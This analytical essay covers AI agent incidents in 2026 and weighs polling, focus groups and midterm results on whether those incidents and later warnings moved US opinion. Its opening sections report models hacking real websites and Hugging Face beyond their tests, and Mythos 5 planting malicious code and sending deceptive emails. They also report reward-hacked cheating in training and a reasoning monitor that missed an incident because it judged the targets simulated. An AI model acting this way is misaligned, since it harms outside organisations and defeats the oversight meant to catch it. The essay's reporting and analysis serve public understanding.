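OpenAI had incidents in Irregular's tests too, and attention soon moved to the contractor. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* puts the firm at the centre of the "'rogue AI' debacle" and overstates its role by linking it to every incident disclosed so far. The Record pointed out that the attack on Hugging Face was a genuine escape and had nothing to do with Irregular.

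Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the incidents to "human oversight". Irregular's engineers had invented a company name for a test and overlooked the fact that it matched a real web address. The test had internet access, and in a handful of runs models attacked the real site. Irregular said this revealed nothing notable about any particular model, because the site was poorly protected and most advanced models could have broken into it.

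Irregular and Anthropic stressed different parts of the instructions. Irregular pointed out that it had told the models where in its own network to find the target and had not told them to attack the real site, while Anthropic pointed out that the models were not told which systems were off limits. These accounts are compatible. Irregular also had a commercial reason not to dwell on faults in the models, because their developers are its customers. According to The Record, Irregular disclosed nothing new in its post and did not say how many incidents there had been.

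Another test that summer makes it harder to blame every incident on a misconfiguration, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the internet. The Record reports that the model invented online personas, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to real developers. Someone could still criticise the institute for taking that risk.

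### What nobody can explain yet

OpenAI and Anthropic have both looked for the causes of their models' behaviour, with limited success. OpenAI found that one of its models had been rewarded during training for increasingly elaborate cheating, which "may have contributed" to the attack. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and its pre-release tests had not revealed a problem this severe.

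OpenAI already had monitoring software but didn't run it. Carelessness is a better explanation for this than limited understanding of AI, since nobody needed a theory of how models acquire goals to turn the software on.

Anthropic's case is less clear. The company tested whether new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught its incidents. These monitors would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the monitor, itself an AI system, judged from the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. A different monitor, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. So Anthropic could have taken a sensible precaution and still missed its most worrying incident, and it learned which precaution would have worked only by testing them.

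METR wants outsiders to investigate such questions. According to The Decoder, it thinks they would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the chance to run the models and search the training data. For the most thorough investigations, they would also retrain models without parts of the data to see which parts produce the behaviour. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to staff and transcripts, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, for an initial eight weeks. METR had narrower access at OpenAI, where the company chose the dates.

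## Did warnings or events move opinion in 2026?

The AI agent incidents became public in July and August 2026, and the best-known warnings followed in September. That order makes the year a rough test of what moves public opinion:

- 16–21 July: Hugging Face announces a break-in, and OpenAI says its own agents were responsible.
- 30 July to early August: Anthropic and Meta disclose that their models have also hacked other organisations.
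- 26 August: OpenAI and outside investigators publish detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack.
- 8–14 September: Coxon resigns from Anthropic, Amodei calls for slower development, and Trump calls the danger a hoax.
- 3 November: Americans vote in the midterm elections.

Few pollsters asked the same question before and after the incidents and warnings, as they would need to do to show a change. Those who did found no large rise in general concern about AI. The clearest increase came in a survey that finished two months before the first incident became public.

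### Questions asked twice

Reuters and Ipsos repeated one question in September and another in October. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* covers the October poll. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) compares this year's answers with last year's in a survey Gallup runs with Bentley University. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) gives several pollsters' interview dates, which matter more here than publication dates.

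| Share who say that | Earlier | Later | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good (Bentley-Gallup) | 31%, 2025 | 39%, 4–11 May 2026 | Neither the incidents nor the September warnings |
| AI will have a negative impact on the US over ten years (Annenberg) | 42%, February–March 2026 | 39%, 16 June–19 July 2026 | The first news of the break-in, just before the end |
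| AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives (Quinnipiac) | 55%, 19–23 March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | The incidents and the warnings |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, 17–20 September 2026 | The warnings |
| AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk (Reuters/Ipsos, voters only) | About the same, August 2025 | 62%, 30 September–5 October 2026 | The incidents and the warnings |

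The Straits Times notes that the 39% in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll was the highest share since the pollsters first asked the question in March. But the 3-point rise from August is within sampling error. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's was similar, the margin for the difference between them is about 4.2 points (the square root of 3² + 3²), so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. Even if opinion had not moved, two polls like these would differ by 3 points or more about one time in six. Each poll would have needed roughly twice as many respondents for a 3-point rise to reach the usual threshold for significance.

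A small rise is still the best guess, but it would be weak evidence about the incidents' effect on opinion, because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed theirs before August. Anyone alarmed by the first news could already have been among the 36%.

Quinnipiac polled before and after both the incidents and the warnings, and its figure fell slightly. If each poll had a margin of about 3 points, the results fit anything from a 6-point fall to a 2-point rise, so they count against a large increase. But Quinnipiac asked about harm in people's day-to-day lives. Someone could read about the attack on Hugging Face, become afraid of what more capable agents might do, and still expect AI to help her plan meals and write emails.

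The October Reuters/Ipsos question is much closer to the subject of the warnings. CNA reports that 62% of registered voters thought AI could get out of control and endanger humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025. This is the best evidence that neither the incidents nor the warnings greatly changed how many people believe in the danger, though "roughly the same" could include a change of a few points. The question also measures only whether people think the danger is possible, so voters who already thought so could have become much more frightened without changing their answers.

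In the same poll, the share of voters who thought the government should not use AI to choose the target of a military strike did rise, from 49% to 57%. The incidents may have contributed, since they showed AI systems attacking targets that nobody had chosen. But the incidents involved hacking, and Anthropic's public quarrel with the Trump administration over autonomous weapons earlier in the year is at least as likely a cause.

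The Bentley-Gallup survey recorded the largest rise in the table, and neither the incidents nor the September warnings can explain it. Among adults under 30, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year. The share of all adults who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 73% to 79%. The rise in the share of all adults who thought AI did more harm than good looks smaller over a longer period. That share was 40% in 2023, so the 2026 result mostly reversed a temporary improvement.

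### What Annenberg's panel adds

The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 of the same people in both waves of its survey. This reduces the influence of chance, because a change can't come from happening to recruit more worried people the second time. These are the changes for the full samples and for the people who took part twice, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals:

| Opinion | Full samples | Same people |
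|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | +11.8 (6.9 to 16.6) | +12.5 (9.0 to 16.1) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | +2.5 (−2.1 to 7.2) | +3.4 (−0.3 to 7.1) |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | −2.4 (−7.2 to 2.4) | −1.4 (−5.1 to 2.3) |

Opposition to the data centres that AI companies rely on rose sharply, while expectations of AI itself hardly changed. Opposition rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats.

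The second wave ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI said that its agents were responsible for the attack. Annenberg's results therefore describe opinion just before most of the news, and they show that resentment of data centres was already growing.

An average can also stay stable while people change their answers in opposite directions. The correlation between each person's expectations of AI's impact in the two waves was 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. Many people gave a different answer four months later, but the changes largely cancelled out. Some of the changes are probably due to careless answers, and some may be real changes of opinion.

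Political leaders could produce the same effect on purpose. If Amodei's essay worried some Democrats in September and Trump's posts reassured a similar number of Republicans, a national poll would show no change even though both men had influenced people. Rutgers University found that the parties' confidence in AI moved in opposite directions like this between 2024 and 2026.

### How to find a trend that isn't there

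Comparing results from two different pollsters could make it look as if the summer's incidents and warnings transformed opinion. In May, 39% of Americans told Gallup that AI did more harm than good. In September, 53% told Quinnipiac that it would do more harm than good in their lives. A 14-point rise would be enormous, but the two pollsters asked different questions.

But Quinnipiac had already found 55% in March, weeks before Gallup's survey. Most of the gap between the two polls probably comes from their answer choices. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that. Roser points out that many people choose a middle answer when they can, and that a pollster who leaves it out pushes them to one side.

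When polls offer different answer options, comparing them can also hide a change in opinion or make opinion seem to fall when it hasn't. Pew polled Americans in February on whether AI was developing too quickly, and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covered an AP-NORC poll on the same question in October. The shares who said it was are almost the same, but only Pew offered "not sure" as an answer. Leaving out the people who chose it raises Pew's share to 75%, and the two polls then appear to show a fall of about 10 points. These figures therefore can't show whether concern about the pace of AI rose, fell or stayed the same.

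Poll results also depend on how pollsters find their respondents. Roser left out polls that let anyone sign up, because they can be very inaccurate. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked the same question of a panel it had recruited at random, 3% agreed.

A survey published after an event may also have been conducted before it. Pew published results on AI and jobs on 16 September, four days after Amodei's essay, but had interviewed people in June. In October, Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) covered a Chapman University survey of American fears, and the presenter asked whether AI was "climbing the ranks". Chapman had collected the data in the spring. According to Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear*, this was also the first year in which the researchers had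 asked about AI, so there was no earlier ranking to compare. About half of the respondents feared that AI would harm the political process. This figure is a useful baseline for next year's survey but doesn't show that fear had risen.

### Too many causes at once

Even if the 3-point rise in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll was real, the warnings may not have caused it, because Americans had other reasons to think worse of AI that year.

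Public concern also grew about jobs and data centres. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up 7 points from a year earlier. Annenberg found growing opposition to data centres, and PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans had become more concerned over the year about AI's effect on the environment. Candidates in the midterms then campaigned on data centres, which reminded voters again of what they disliked.

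A person who tells a pollster that AI is having a negative impact on society could have any of these causes in mind. To separate them, researchers need people who were exposed to one but not the others. For data centres, they might be able to compare towns where a company wants to build a data centre with similar towns where nobody does. But the September warnings reached the whole country in the same week, so there is no comparable group that missed them.

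More frequent polls would help only a little. Coxon resigned on a Tuesday, Amodei published his essay that Saturday, and Trump replied the following Monday. A pollster would have needed a large new sample almost every day to separate their effects, and many people would have heard about all three together anyway.

### A focus group hears about Hugging Face

Engagious came closer to comparing a warning with an event. It ran focus groups on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants took dial tests, turning a dial up or down as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message.

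In the July script, the argument for taking catastrophic risks seriously was that Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run the companies that build the technology, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three names with the story of the Hugging Face attack and a simple explanation of why it was worrying. According to Engagious, the danger had seemed like conjecture in July but now seemed real to both sides. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified.

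Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax can't explain the conservatives' doubts, because he didn't make it until September. Musk's name was not enough to persuade them, although he had supported Trump's election campaign. They may have distrusted company leaders in general, as most Americans do, or suspected a sales pitch.

Participants in the July groups supported all six of the policies that Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

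- The Department of Energy tests AI systems for dangers.
- AI companies report worrying incidents.
- Companies have a way to switch off an AI system in a crisis.
- The United States tightens its limits on exports of AI chips.
- States can pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing.
- Local people get more say over data centres.

This matches the national polls, in which more people support safety standards than fear for human survival. It also means the Hugging Face story wasn't needed to win support for these measures. At most, it could have made people care more about them, but Engagious doesn't report measuring that.

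Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried instead that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. Some conservative men worried that American rules would not constrain China, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

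Engagious also tested an optimistic script, which promised longer lives, more food and a stronger economy. Participants didn't believe many of its claims, including that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use or be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. They may have been reacting to this script more than to optimism about AI. Engagious was looking for a compelling case for safety rules and called this one the "opposition" script, so it had less reason to make it persuasive. A company with a good advertising agency would probably produce a more convincing one.

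### How much can the focus groups show?

Engagious compared one round of groups with another held weeks later, rather than randomly assigning people to hear about the company leaders or about Hugging Face. By the later round, more details of the attack had come out, and Engagious had changed other parts of the script. For the August version, it added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. It also dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had not worked well, and used the claim that AI is dehumanising, which worked well. A listener who liked the new opening might have been more willing to believe what followed.

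Participants in August mentioned *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several other films. Engagious thinks this may be because its script had brought up Hollywood. One person's horror can also spread to the rest of a focus group. Engagious doesn't give the number of participants or their scores, only its judgement that the effect was "sizable".

The script was also written to persuade. It described a model that escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. A listener who had been told that OpenAI had left its usual safeguards off and had not run its monitoring software might have concluded that the company was careless and been less worried about AI in general.

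The focus groups are useful for finding messages worth testing in an experiment. They suggest that some people who dismiss a warning from a company leader will respond to a real example, but they can't show how many.

### Did statements and events work together?

The focus group participants who became alarmed hadn't witnessed an event themselves, but had listened to someone describe it and explain why it mattered. The August script was itself a warning, based on an example instead of on famous names, so the focus groups don't show that only events persuade people.

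About a month after the attack became public, Engagious found that most of its focus group participants didn't know about it. A month later, 69% of Americans said in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that they had followed the AI companies' calls for a slowdown. The two results aren't directly comparable, because people tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news and the focus groups weren't a representative sample. Still, the September warnings may have reached many people who had missed the attack. Amodei gave the attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down, so some readers would have heard of it from him.

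The attack could also have made the warning more believable. Suppose that among 100 sceptics, the warning alone would convince 2, a plain account of the attack would convince 3, and the two together would convince 15. Without the warning, 12 of those 15 would remain sceptical, and without the attack, 13 would. Most of the effect would then depend on having both, so it would make no sense to ask which one moved opinion.

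This is only a possibility. If the combination were as powerful nationally as it seemed in the focus groups, belief that AI could get out of control should have risen by October, but the Reuters/Ipsos poll found that it had hardly changed. Perhaps short news reports have less effect than a script that holds people's attention from start to finish. Or the people who found the story convincing may already have thought the danger possible.

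### Did AI safety influence votes in November?

AI played a visible part in the midterm elections, mainly through data centres. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or objected to data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped the centres. The opponents' one loss was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a proposal to review such developments.

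Accounts differ on how much this mattered to the national result. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats, who won control of Congress. But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said only 1% of voters in its post-election polling named AI as what drove their vote, which put it last on the list. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026), however, reports from exit polls that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters.

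Both polls can be right, since a voter who chose a candidate mainly because of prices could still call data centres a major factor. Comparing Cygnal's 1% with the 6% who named AI among their two most important issues in The Argument's poll that summer does not show that voters had lost interest.

CBS found that most voters who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats. Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centres, so this doesn't show that the issue won the party those votes. Most Republicans also opposed a local data centre and still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

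None of this is good evidence that fear of losing control of AI changed votes. The data centre objections that Mills describes were mostly about electricity bills, water and the environment. People in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless" and complained that hardly anybody works in them. Annenberg had found 61% of respondents opposed to a data centre in their area by mid-July, before most of the incidents became public and well before the September warnings.

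The warnings may have influenced opinion indirectly. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued after the election that AI executives' warnings about job losses and other risks had added to people's anxiety, and that this affected how they saw the data centres. CBS found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby. This fits Persily's argument, but people who resent a noisy data centre nearby might also come to dislike AI because of it.

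Voters who cared about AI safety often had no obvious way to vote for it. The Los Angeles Times reports that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in dealing with AI. A vote against a data centre, by contrast, was a clear choice. When asked which businesses the Democrats should crack down on after the election, Buchanan's respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.
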